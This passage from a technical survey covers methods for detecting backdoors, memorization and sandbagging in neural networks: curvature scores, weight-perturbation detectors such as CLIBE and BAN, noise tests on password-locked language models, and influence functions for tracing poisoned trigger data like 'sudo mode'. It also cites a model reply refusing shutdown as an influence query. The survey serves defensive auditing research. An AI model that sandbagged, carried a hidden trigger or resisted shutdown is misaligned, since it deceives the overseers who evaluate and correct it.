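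The cosine similarity between the curvature scores and the leave-one-out scores was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These values overstate the agreement, since two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.75. The baseline is lower for long-tailed scores like these curvatures, so the agreement is probably real but hard to judge from the cosine alone.

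A test with deliberately mislabeled images is easier to interpret. Garg and colleagues compared their score with the network's lack of confidence in the given label and with Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors. The table gives the AUROC for separating mislabeled images from the rest.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Low confidence | Confident Learning | Input curvature |
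|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.842 | 0.924 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.815 | 0.934 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.850 | 0.831 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 0.834 | 0.846 | 0.843 |

Curvature did best when errors were rare, which is the more relevant case for hidden behavior. It also revealed mistakes that the leave-one-out scores missed. In one version of the experiment, 45 of the 100 ImageNet images with the highest curvature were duplicates with conflicting labels.

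Averaging over epochs is important because of saturation. On CIFAR-100, the average curvature of the training images rose until the network began to overfit, then fell as the network's predictions became more confident. Agreement with the leave-one-out scores also declined late in training, so an auditor who has only the finished model would get a less reliable score.

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, looked for a theoretical reason why the score works. Under several assumptions about training, they prove that

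$$|\text{mem}_i| \le \frac{1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{curvature at } x_i \text{ without training on } x_i\big] + c_1,$$

where $L$ is the largest possible loss. The constant $c_1$ includes the term $(4m-1)\gamma/L$, in which $m$ is the number of training examples and $\gamma$ bounds the gap between training and test loss. With 50,000 examples, this term alone exceeds 1 unless $\gamma/L$ is below about 0.000005. Since a memorization score cannot exceed 1 anyway, the bound says nothing in most realistic cases.

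Their measurements are more informative. They sorted the training images into 50 groups by memorization score and found a nearly linear relation between each group's average score and its highest curvature, averaged over 1,000 models for CIFAR-100 and 100 for ImageNet. But a clean trend across groups can hide a lot of scatter among individual images, especially when the trend uses only each group's highest curvature.

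Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy found in *Curvature Clues* (2024) that images a model has not seen have higher input curvature, on average, than its training images. They used this difference to infer whether an image was in the training set, estimating the curvature from the model's outputs alone. With training sets of about 5,000 CIFAR-100 images or more, their method outperformed earlier ones. A runtime detector that flags high input curvature would therefore also flag unfamiliar but harmless inputs.

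In image generators, curvature indicates memorization better for whole models than for single examples. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained generators on small sets of photographs until most of the generators produced only copies. The average curvature on training images rose with the share of copies. These models train on squared error, which doesn't saturate. On unseen images, the curvature fell at first, then rose once the model began to memorize heavily, while the loss kept falling. But an individual image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it.

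Second derivatives may not be necessary. In *Towards Memorization Estimation*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025) sum each example's loss over training, which requires no extra computation and is 10,000 times faster than leave-one-out methods. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses this sum in place of leave-one-out scores, and *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (2026) proposes a similar sum of input gradients. Both sums require access to the training process.

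### Why text is harder

A word can't change by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Language models convert each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and we can take derivatives with respect to those numbers. But a small step away from one token's embedding usually leads to a point that corresponds to no token, and the next real token may be too far away for second derivatives to predict what happens there. In the gated model, a partial trigger could reveal the branch, but a single-token trigger has no partial form in text. A researcher with access to the model can feed it embeddings that lie between two tokens, but has to know which token to move toward.

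Averaging is also harder for text. A trigger in the corner of a photograph can be in the same place in every image, so its contribution adds up across images, but a trigger phrase can occur anywhere in a prompt and shifts all the words after it. The input Hessian also loses its size advantage, since a prompt of 100 tokens with 4,096 numbers each gives it 168 billion entries. Partly for these reasons, research on memorized text has looked at the weights instead, as Merullo and colleagues did.

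Granziol and Flynn fine-tuned GPT-2 to answer harmful questions when the prompt contained the password "masterofthemanor" and to refuse otherwise. They ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it appeared in the top eigenvector of the input Hessian. The password's five tokens ranked between 30,311th and 48,693rd in the clean model, and between 57th and 97th in the backdoored one.

That is a large shift, but the top token on the list was about 40 times as strong as any part of the password. Others near the top, such as "assium" and "chemicals", probably came from the harmful answers in the fine-tuning data. An auditor who suspected the first 100 tokens would still have about nine billion ways to arrange five of them into a password. The attack also used the password unusually often, in half of the fine-tuning examples.

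## Large weight changes that bring out a dormant behavior

Derivatives on clean inputs cannot reveal weights behind a fully closed gate, but a large enough weight change can open the gate, as lowering the threshold did in the gated model. Random sampling would rarely find such a change, so some researchers search for a limited weight change that produces a suspicious output on ordinary inputs, and compare the result with the same search on clean models. The search doesn't require a triggered input, so it suits a pre-deployment audit.

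A directed search is far more powerful than random noise of the same size. Suppose a unit adds up 768 terms of size 1 with random signs, which typically gives a total of about 28 in either direction. Changing every weight by 7% in a random direction shifts the total by about 2. Changing every weight by 7% in the most helpful direction shifts it by 54. (The search usually follows gradients, so it needs a random starting point or a smooth gate that leaves some slope.)

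### A search for hidden labels in text classifiers

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to find backdoors in text classifiers. The triggers were a writing style, a sentence structure, or a continuation written by a language model, rather than fixed phrases. For example, an attacker might rewrite "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The classifier then gives the attacker's label to every sentence with the second structure, so searching for trigger words reveals little.

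The auditor needs the model's weights and a general collection of texts, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the suspect model on the texts and keep those it classifies with more than 90% confidence.
2. Choose a source label and a suspected target label, such as "toxic" and "harmless", and take up to 80 texts with the source label.
3. Search for a limited change to one attention layer that makes the model give these texts the target label and represent them similarly.
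4. Run the changed model on other texts with the source label. For each, record the target label's score minus the highest other score.
5. Measure how widely these differences spread. Repeat for every pair of labels and keep the smallest spread.

The change in step 3 multiplies the weights $W$ by factors close to 1:

$$W' = (1+\delta)\odot W, \qquad \|\delta_{\text{column}}\| \le \epsilon.$$

For BERT, a small language model from 2018, the team set $\epsilon = 2$. Each column has 768 weights, so this allows a typical change of 7% per weight. The team let the changed layer affect only ten tokens of each chosen text, to prevent the search from merely memorizing the texts.

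In step 5, the auditor measures the spread of the differences by their entropy. The auditor sorts them into bins of width 0.5 and computes $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share in bin $i$. An even spread over three bins gives an entropy of 1.10, and an even spread over 18 bins gives 2.89. In one comparison, a backdoored toxicity classifier had an entropy of 1.11 and a clean one had 2.89. The auditor classifies a model as backdoored if its entropy is below 2.0.

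The reasoning is that a backdoored model already contains a shortcut to the target label, so a change that opens it for a few texts opens it for nearly all. Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer network with normally distributed data. Let $\mu$ be the average token vector of clean inputs from the class under attack, and let the trigger add $\mu_t$ to one token. For the backdoored weights $w$, there are nearby weights $w'$ with

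$$w'^\top \mu = w^\top(\mu + \mu_t),$$

so a small rotation of the weights does to a clean input what the trigger would do. In the clean network, no change of the same relative size flips the label. The proof assumes that the trigger's shift is small compared with $\mu$.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The team tested the method on 1,080 backdoored and 960 clean classifiers for sentiment, toxicity and news topics, all built from BERT or a similar model, RoBERTa. The AUROC here measures how well the method separates backdoored models from clean ones, rather than how well it separates inputs. The columns for all classes average results across eight combinations of model and dataset, while those for one class come from BERT news classifiers whose trigger works on a single class.

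| Trigger | Detected, all classes | AUROC, all classes | Detected, one class | AUROC, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 97% | 0.98 | 75% | 0.90 |
| Writing style | 95% | 0.99 | 96% | 0.99 |
| Sentence structure | 89% | 0.97 | 58% | 0.76 |

The same score detected 80% to 100% of the backdoored news classifiers with the weight change, but only 3% to 38% without it.

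Attackers who knew the method did not gain much. When the team froze the layer that the auditor changes and hid the backdoor in earlier layers, the method still detected at least 97% of the models. Training the backdoor to give widely scattered scores worked somewhat better, lowering detection to just over 70% for triggers based on sentence structure.

The method wrongly flagged 3.4% of clean models on average and 10% in the worst combination. If one shared model in 1,000 had a backdoor, an auditor would get about 36 false alarms for every real one. Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face and flagged three. Two were just below the threshold and misclassified few test triggers, and two false alarms in 49 models would fit the expected rate. The third, a toxicity classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of texts with a machine-written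 continuation. The team suspects a planted backdoor, though an accidental weakness to comments padded with extra text could produce the same result.

### Curvature after the change

Zeng and colleagues also measured second derivatives to check their reasoning, though the detector does not use them. They took ten backdoored and ten clean models, changed their weights to favor the target label, and estimated the sum of the squared Hessian eigenvalues for the 1.8 million weights in the changed matrices, much as Garg and colleagues did for the input Hessian. The sum was clearly smaller in the backdoored models, which means that they had reached a flatter region. The team takes this as a sign that the change should carry over to new texts.

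Karim and colleagues found the opposite, that backdoored image classifiers are sharper than clean ones. But they measured curvature at the trained weights, while Zeng's team measured it after the large weight change. Zeng's team also used the difference between two scores instead of cross-entropy. This difference does not saturate, so high confidence alone does not explain the flatness. However, the check covered only one kind of trigger, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found that flatness poorly predicts generalization in image transformers. The much larger test of the detector is better evidence that the weight changes generalize.

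### Damaging noise in image classifiers

The method in *BAN* does not require trying one target label after another. It multiplies each neuron's weights $w$ and bias $b$ by factors close to 1, and searches for the factors that do the most damage on clean images:

$$\max_{|\delta|,\,|\xi| \le \epsilon}\; L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\; (1+\xi)\odot b\big).$$

Noise in the weights of a backdoored network tends to activate the backdoor, so the errors concentrate in the attacker's target class, whereas a clean network's errors spread over many classes.

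Results varied a lot between searches, so the team added a second step. They look for a mask over the features just before the last layer that keeps those the network needs to answer correctly. They then remove those features and see what the noisy network predicts from the rest. If most images now fall into one class, they conclude that the network has a backdoor.

They tested the method on 60 clean networks and 300 networks backdoored with five attacks, all trained on CIFAR-10 and covering three architectures. On average, it classified 97.2% correctly, compared with 86.4% for an improved version of the best earlier method, BTI-DBF. (The abstract gives the gain as 9.99 percentage points, but these averages differ by 10.8.) It raised no false alarms, although with 60 clean networks the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%. It was 1.37 times as fast as BTI-DBF on CIFAR-10 and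 5.11 times as fast on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where it took 19 minutes instead of 97.

Some of BAN's accuracy comes from the mask. The improved version of BTI-DBF uses the same mask without weight noise, and on one architecture it was correct 96.7% of the time, almost as often as BAN (98.3%). On the other two, it was correct only about 81% of the time, compared with 95% and 98% for BAN. The two methods differ in other ways, so this comparison is only a rough measure of what the noise adds.

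A repair experiment gives separate evidence that the noise affects the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images lowered the average attack success rate from 99% to 39% and hardly affected two of the five attacks. When the network was also trained to answer correctly under the damaging noise, the average fell to 2%, and accuracy on clean images dropped by 1.4 percentage points. One would expect this if clean images alone provide little gradient for the backdoor's weights.

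### Random noise as a test for sandbagging

Random noise requires no search, and there is a case where it might be enough. In 2024, Tice and colleagues proposed adding it to a model's weights to detect sandbagging. Noise should only make a model worse if it is already doing its best. But if the model is sandbagging, noise may disrupt the mechanism that holds it back before it damages the ability itself, and the score rises. As Taylor and colleagues describe the test, one tries several noise levels with several random seeds and computes

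$$\xi = \frac{\text{highest accuracy with any noise level and seed}}{\text{average accuracy without noise}}.$$

The original experiments used multiple-choice questions. They found that noise sometimes improved sandbagging models, including password-locked ones, while ordinary models tended to get worse.

Taylor's team, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, retested the idea after their auditing game. They used low-rank noise, which has fewer independent random numbers than noise on every weight. They replicated the effect with models that were simply told to underperform, whose accuracy typically doubled. But with the game's two password-locked models, each with 70 billion weights, the noise multiplied accuracy by an average of only 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were not.

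The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.018$) but too small to be very useful. If both sets of ratios are normally distributed with the reported spreads (0.116 and 0.076), the AUROC is only about 0.66. The ratio also tends to exceed 1 because it compares the best of many runs with an average. For example, if a model gets each of 100 questions right half the time regardless of noise, the best of 20 independent runs will average about 59 correct answers, for a ratio of 1.19.

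The ratio was also high for models that were underperforming for innocent reasons. It correlated at 0.74 with how far a model's performance had fallen below that of the model it came from, and the pattern was similar when the researchers supplied the password. Noise therefore seems to show that a model could do better, but not whether the underperformance is deliberate.

Adding noise to the activations has similar limits. In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Roger (2025) told a model with 7 billion weights to answer like a toddler who can't count. Noise clearly helped it solve arithmetic problems when it answered directly, but only moderately when it reasoned step by step. On a password-locked mathematics model, noise did not help at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. At temperature 1, which allows more variation, even the best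 of 100 random directions helped only a little. According to a comment on the post, an optimized direction raised a password-locked model's score on a mathematics test from 3% to 23%.

Other targeted changes recover more. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) studies three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and four ways of making them sandbag. In some cases, resetting one direction in the activations of a single layer restored full performance. In the hardest case, this failed at every layer, but inserting stored attention data from a password worked. The exact password mattered little, which could help an auditor who doesn't know it.

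Training on one correct example is also a directed weight change, and it was the most effective method in the auditing game. It raised one locked model's score on hacking exercises from 28% to 64%, while the password raised it only to 41%. This model sandbagged only on the hacking exercises, and training on other tasks did not help it. The auditors missed this model because they ran out of time before training it on those exercises. One harmless model also improved, from 55% to 65% on difficult science questions, and the auditors wrongly continued to suspect it.

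### What the auditor has to know in advance

All of these methods require some idea of what the hidden behavior would look like. Zeng and colleagues check every pair of labels, which takes 12 searches for four labels and 9,900 for a hundred. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have about a billion pairs, and most harmful replies are many tokens long. BAN avoids this guesswork because an image classifier's errors can only fall into a few classes. Noise tests for sandbagging require tasks with known answers, and the auditor has to pick the tasks on which the model is holding back.

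Zeng's team extended their method to text generators with up to 1.3 billion weights, which produced toxic text when a certain word or name appeared. They attached a toxicity detector and searched for weight changes that raised its score. The search identified 80% to 100% of the backdoored models, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. But the team knew to look for toxicity, and the same search would probably miss a model that inserts subtle vulnerabilities into code unless the auditor had a detector for those.

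The auditor also has to limit the size of the weight change, because otherwise the search can make any classifier, even a clean one, give every text the same label. The right limit depends on the model. A limit of 2.0 worked for BERT, but the team chose 1.1 for RoBERTa, which has a very similar design. They set these limits using a small number of clean models trained to classify news. The same values then worked for sentiment and toxicity, so the clean models don't have to perform the same task as the suspect model. However, for a version of the method that looks for fixed trigger phrases, the team lowered the entropy threshold from 2.0 to 1.8 after testing eight more clean models. For a large language model with a new architecture, an auditor may have no clean models to use in setting the limit or the threshold. The auditor also needs access to the weights, as *Option-Order Randomisation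 Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes for the noise test.

Even tests on a good set of clean models may underestimate false alarms. The clean classifiers in these experiments were trained normally, without the added harmless conditional behaviors that a fair comparison of Hessians also needs. A weight change could bring out a legitimate behavior that few inputs normally trigger, as well as a malicious one.

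## Influence functions and their record in large models

Searching for a weight change that reveals hidden behavior requires some idea of what that behavior looks like. An influence function starts from an output the model has already produced, such as a single hostile reply, and estimates how much each training example contributed to it. If an attacker planted the behavior with a few dozen examples, these might appear together at the top when the training data is ranked by influence. An investigator needs the weights, the training data and at least one odd output, so the method is better suited to tracing a known incident than to auditing a model that has so far behaved well.

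### From a training example to an output

Suppose the trained weights $w^*$ minimize $L$, the average loss over $N$ training examples. Now give example $j$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum $w_\epsilon$, the gradient is again zero:

$$\nabla L(w_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla\ell_j(w_\epsilon) = 0.$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero as well. At $\epsilon = 0$, this gives

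$$H\,\frac{dw_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\ell_j = 0, \qquad \frac{dw_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell_j.$$

Removing the example means setting $\epsilon = -1/N$. Let $\ell_q$ be the loss on the query, the output under investigation. Multiplying the weight change by the query's gradient gives the influence score:

$$\Delta\ell_q \approx \frac1N\,\nabla\ell_q^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_j.$$

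A positive score means that removing the example would make the output less likely, so the example supported it.

A model with one weight that learns the average of 100 numbers is a quick check of the formula. With half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian of the loss is 1. If the average is 2 and one of the numbers is 12, the formula predicts that removing that number lowers the weight by 0.1, and the true decrease is 0.101.

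Influence functions use curvature through $H^{-1}$, which divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the eigenvalue. Agreement between the gradients of a query and a training example therefore counts for more along flat directions than along sharp ones. This should help with backdoors if they lie mostly in flat directions, as Keenan and colleagues argue.

The division can even cancel dilution. Suppose only $m$ poisoned examples use a direction, and each has curvature $\kappa$ along it. The average curvature is then $m\kappa/N$. If the gradients of the query and the example have components $g_q$ and $g_j$ along this direction, the score is

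$$\frac1N\cdot\frac{g_q\,g_j}{m\kappa/N} = \frac{g_q\,g_j}{m\kappa}.$$

The size of the dataset has dropped out, so ten poisoned examples among a million get the same scores as ten among a thousand.

### Finding attacked predictions

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses influence scores to detect training-set attacks. An attacker who can add only a few training examples needs each one to have a large effect. An attacked prediction should therefore have unusually many highly influential examples, while most ordinary predictions have many weak influences and very few strong ones. The method computes the scores for every input the defender is worried about, flags inputs with an anomalous pattern, and removes the training examples responsible. It doesn't require clean reference data or knowledge of the type of attack.

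Existing influence scores were not good enough for this. In one test, a classifier learned to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 ordinary images and 150 handwritten zeros labeled as airplanes. Those 150 images should be the most influential when the classifier sees a new zero, but the existing methods consistently failed to rank them highly.

Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the failure to low loss. An example's gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output, multiplied by the gradient of that output. For logistic loss, that slope has size $1-q$, where $q$ is the probability of the correct label. An example with $q = 0.9999$ therefore gets a score 5,000 times smaller than one with $q = 0.5$, even if their output gradients are the same. With squared error, an example that the model fits perfectly has a score of zero. Poisoned examples with a consistent trigger are often easy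 to learn, so their scores can be tiny by the end of training.

The remedy is to divide every gradient by its length, which leaves only its direction. This renormalization improved every method tested, and in one case raised a measure of ranking quality for rare items 25-fold. The best method, gradient aggregated similarity, adds up the cosine similarities between the two gradients at several points during training. It often found all the malicious examples without flagging any clean ones. The experiments covered images, text and speech, and included an attacker who optimized the poisoned examples to evade detection.

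Gradient aggregated similarity is a renormalized version of TracIn, which sums products of gradients over the course of training. It does not use a Hessian, so its success is evidence that gradients can trace a backdoor to its source but provides little evidence about whether curvature helps.

### Missing minima and inverses

The derivation assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss and that the Hessian has an inverse. Neither is usually true of a large network. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and some of the Hessian's eigenvalues are negative. Others are zero, for example along a direction that rescales a ReLU unit's weights without changing the network's output, so the Hessian has no inverse.

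Researchers therefore replace $H^{-1}$ with $(G + \gamma I)^{-1}$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix and $\gamma$ is the damping. Damping has the same effect as adding a penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2$ to the loss. Samplers that estimate the local learning coefficient use the same penalty to keep samples near the trained weights.

Computing the product of this inverse and a gradient $g$ is a further source of error. A common method, LiSSA, starts with $u = g$ and repeats

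$$u \leftarrow u - \eta\,\big[(G+\gamma I)\,u - g\big],$$

estimating $G$ from a new batch each time. Klochkov and Liu show that this may never settle if the batches are too small, even with a suitable step size $\eta$. They derive settings from the trace and the top eigenvalue. For Mistral with a damping of 5, they recommend at least 200 tokens per batch and 2,000 steps, compared with 30 tokens and 500 steps for a model with 1.3 billion weights. Some reported failures of influence functions may therefore be failures of the solver.

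### Disagreement with retraining

The obvious test of an influence score is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the actual change with the predicted one. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow image classifiers but often wrong for deep and wide ones, and very imprecise on ImageNet. They also depended on the choice of test image and on training settings such as weight decay.

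Part of the disagreement comes from the test. Two training runs on the same data produce different models if the random starting weights or the order of the examples differ. Suppose that removing one example raises the loss on a query by 0.001, and that the loss varies by about 0.05 from run to run. Measuring the effect with a standard error of half its size would require training 20,000 models with the example and 20,000 without it.

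Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement into five parts:

1. Retraining starts from random weights, while the formula describes a change from the trained ones.
2. Damping holds the weights close to their current values.
3. If training stopped early, retraining for longer also changes the model in ways unrelated to the removed example.
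4. The formula is only a linear approximation.
5. The solver is inexact.

They measured all five on tasks ranging from regression to language modeling. The first three accounted for most of the disagreement, and for most networks the last two were at least ten times smaller. The formula thus works well as an approximation, but of something other than retraining. It estimates the solution of

$$\min_w\; \frac1N\sum_i D_i(w, w^*) + \epsilon\,\ell_j(w) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2,$$

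where $D_i$ measures how far the output on training example $i$ has moved from its current value. In other words, the model puts slightly more or less weight on one example while keeping its other predictions and its weights nearly unchanged. Bae and colleagues argue that this is still useful for finding influential or mislabeled examples, and in some cases more useful than retraining, which mixes in the effect of longer training.

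*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) similarly concludes that influence functions can predict what happens when one fine-tunes a model on a slightly changed loss, but only for a limited time before the predictions become less accurate.

Whether a hidden behavior survives can depend on whether the model is changed locally or retrained. The two-weight model fits its triggered examples perfectly. If a developer deletes all of them and continues training from the current weights, every gradient is zero and the backdoor stays. If the developer restarts training without them from $w_2 = 0$, $w_2$ never changes and the backdoor never forms. The influence scores are all zero, which correctly predicts the first outcome but not the second.

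### When damping removes the curvature

Damping can also defeat the purpose of using a Hessian. Suppose the gradients of a query and a training example both have a component of 1 along a sharp direction (eigenvalue 100) and a component of 0.1 along a flat direction (eigenvalue 0.01). Without the factor $1/N$, the two directions contribute as follows.

| Damping | Sharp direction | Flat direction |
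|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 10,000 | 0.000099 | 0.000001 |

Without damping, the flat direction contributes 100 times as much as the sharp one. With a damping of 10,000, the sharp direction contributes 99 times as much as the flat one, almost the same ratio as in a plain product of gradients.

Damping also brings dilution back. In the example with $m$ poisoned examples, the score becomes

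$$\frac{g_q\,g_j}{m\kappa + N\gamma}.$$

With ten poisoned examples among a million, $\kappa = 1$ and a damping of only 0.01, the score is about 1,000 times smaller than without damping. (Bayesian influence functions avoid the inverse by sampling weights.)

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that this happens in practice. They prove that if most eigenvalues are zero, $(H + \gamma I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\gamma$, with an error of about $\|H\|/\gamma^2$, where $\|H\|$ is the top eigenvalue. But that error is small compared with $1/\gamma$ only if the damping $\gamma$ is much larger than the top eigenvalue. In Mistral, a damping of 5 would make the flat directions nearly indistinguishable, but the inverse would still shrink the sharpest direction over 1,000 times as much as the flat ones.

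Their experiments are closer to the problem of hidden behavior than most. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion weights, on data in which certain phrases, such as "sudo mode", triggered harmful answers. Given a triggered output, each method had to find a training example with the same trigger. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was correct, for datasets with one, three and five triggers. DataInf is another way to approximate the inverse Hessian.

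| Method | Llama-2, 1 | Llama-2, 3 | Llama-2, 5 | Mistral, 1 | Mistral, 3 | Mistral, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product, no Hessian | 72.0% | 32.7% | 42.6% | 82.0% | 39.0% | 20.0% |
| LiSSA | 72.0% | 37.0% | 42.6% | 82.0% | 39.0% | 20.0% |
| DataInf | 73.0% | 52.0% | 26.0% | 79.0% | 31.0% | 16.3% |
| Similarity of activations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |

LiSSA matched the plain gradient product in five of the six columns, as expected if the inverse Hessian was nearly a multiple of the identity matrix. If the five triggers were equally common, a poisoned example picked at random would be correct 20% of the time, and the gradient-based methods did no better than that on Mistral. In another test, with 20 harmful examples among 250, these methods ranked a harmful example first for between 0.1% and 21% of harmful outputs, compared with 8% for a random pick.

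These poor results have more than one possible cause. Li and colleagues define the score with unnormalized gradients, so some poisoned examples may have scored low because their loss was low. They also assume that examples with the same trigger are the most influential, without removing individual examples to check.

Another of their arguments is weaker. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama-2's weights equally far, but the harmless data raised the success rate of harmful prompts by 0.24 percentage points and the harmful data raised it by 90.7. They conclude that weight changes may not reliably reflect behavior. But an influence score depends on the direction of a weight change as well as its length, and the two changes probably went in different directions.

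### Up to 52 billion weights

The largest early study, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), was more favorable. It used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. The largest model in earlier work was an image model with 300 million. Grosse, Bae and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue, which is far milder than a fixed value of 5 would be for a model like Mistral.

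Retraining such models would have taken too much compute, so they tested the scores against the local objective that Bae and colleagues proposed, using small networks and the 810-million-weight model. EK-FAC agreed with this objective about as well as LiSSA did and was much faster. Both did better than plain gradient products, so including curvature improved the scores. In the language model, the sequences that plain gradient products ranked highest had no noticeable relationship to the query.

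One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. In the smallest model, the most influential texts only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", while in the largest they shared its theme. The most influential text in the largest model was a scene from a novel in which a lonely spaceship computer pleads with its crew to stay.

Grosse and colleagues found that, for most outputs, influence was spread over many texts. In the eight queries they plotted, adding any single text would multiply the probability of the output by at most $e$ (about 2.7). A planted behavior that depends on a few examples might therefore look unusual, as it does in Hammoudeh and Lowd's detector.

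But the investigator would first have to find those examples. Grosse and colleagues scanned about 10 million sequences of 512 tokens for most of their experiments. In a training set of a trillion tokens, that is about 0.5% of the data, so the scan would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of ten poisoned sequences. They also tried first filtering the data for texts that share words with the query. This filter would help with an unusual trigger phrase, but it would miss texts related to the query only by meaning.

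Later studies tested whether the top-ranked texts contain what the model needed to learn. Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), a document stating the answer to a factual question was among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. The scores could be wrong, or models could learn facts partly from documents that don't state them.

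### A test with the source removed

Sindlinger and colleagues separated these possibilities better by controlling what the model could learn from. They worked in three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical rule or a fact, and find the training sentences that contain it.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
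3. Compute influence scores in the first model and check whether the sentences from step 1 come out on top.

The models had 125 million or 356 million weights and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The table shows the largest training runs. For grammar, the model has to rank a correct sentence above an incorrect one, so guessing scores 50%. For facts, it has to rank the right answer first in three different phrasings, which is almost impossible by chance.

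| Property | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, sentences removed | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 |
| Words that need a negation ("not playing anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 |
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 |
| Facts, public-domain and openly licensed texts | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 |
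| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 |

The team compared three methods that all divide gradients by their length. GradSim uses no curvature, TrackStar estimates it from products of compressed gradients, and the third method estimates it with K-FAC. The baseline was BM25, a standard text search that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. To isolate the property, the team subtracted each training sentence's score for the incorrect test sentence from its score for the correct one. They searched about 5 million sentences, and the next table shows what share of the top ten contained the property.

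| Property | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Words that need a negation | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | below K-FAC |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | below K-FAC |
| Word order in questions | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | about equal to K-FAC |

K-FAC averaged 54% on grammar, while GradSim and TrackStar each averaged 40%. Good curvature estimates therefore help, as Hong and colleagues also found in much smaller networks. Refining the estimates further added little. In a smaller search, EK-FAC averaged 56.1%, compared with 55.9% for K-FAC applied in the same way.

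On facts, TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC, but no method exceeded 35% on the mixed texts or 26% on Wikipedia. Text search did worse on facts when the team subtracted the score for the wrong answer, and substantially better when they used only the score for the right answer.

The other top-ranked sentences may still have been relevant despite the low figures. For reflexives, many used constructions similar to the right one, such as "the boy hurt his knee". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, for example only Paris for the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and 19% mentioned both. Some hits were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team attributes these to the correction for low loss, which divides by gradient length and so gives a single mention more weight in a very short sentence.

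Some of the apparent errors may also come from the experiment. In a hand check, only 62% of the sentences that the filter for word order in questions selected were right, and the filter missed 38% of those it should have found. With Wikipedia, the model trained without the removed sentences lost 261 facts but gained 158 that the original model had gotten wrong. The team attributes the gains to the removal of competing answers. But the two models also saw their data in different orders, and each was trained only once, so chance may have caused some of the gains and losses, and no method could trace a chance loss to the removed sentences.

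### Behaviors learned from a handful of examples

The facts are the closest match to a planted behavior, because some appeared in as few as ten training sentences. Ten sentences picked at random from 5 million would almost never include one of these, so even the 26% for Wikipedia is far above chance. An investigator could use such a ranking as a list of leads, but not as proof of where a behavior came from.

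Influence scores can be more accurate when there are fewer poisoned examples. In Granziol's kernel model with $c = 10$, 90 poisoned examples have a combined effect of 0.9, but their scores add up to only 0.09 because the others nearly make up for the loss of any one example. With ten poisoned examples, the combined effect is 0.5 and the scores add up to 0.25, so they are too low by a factor of two instead of ten.

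An investigator who has a triggered output can also use Sindlinger and colleagues' subtraction, comparing the hostile reply with a normal reply to the same prompt. This should filter out training texts that merely resemble the prompt. But if the trigger has unusual wording, an ordinary text search may find the poisoned examples with much less computation. Gradients are more useful when the source and the behavior share few words, as with the recipes that made Dubiński's model misaligned.

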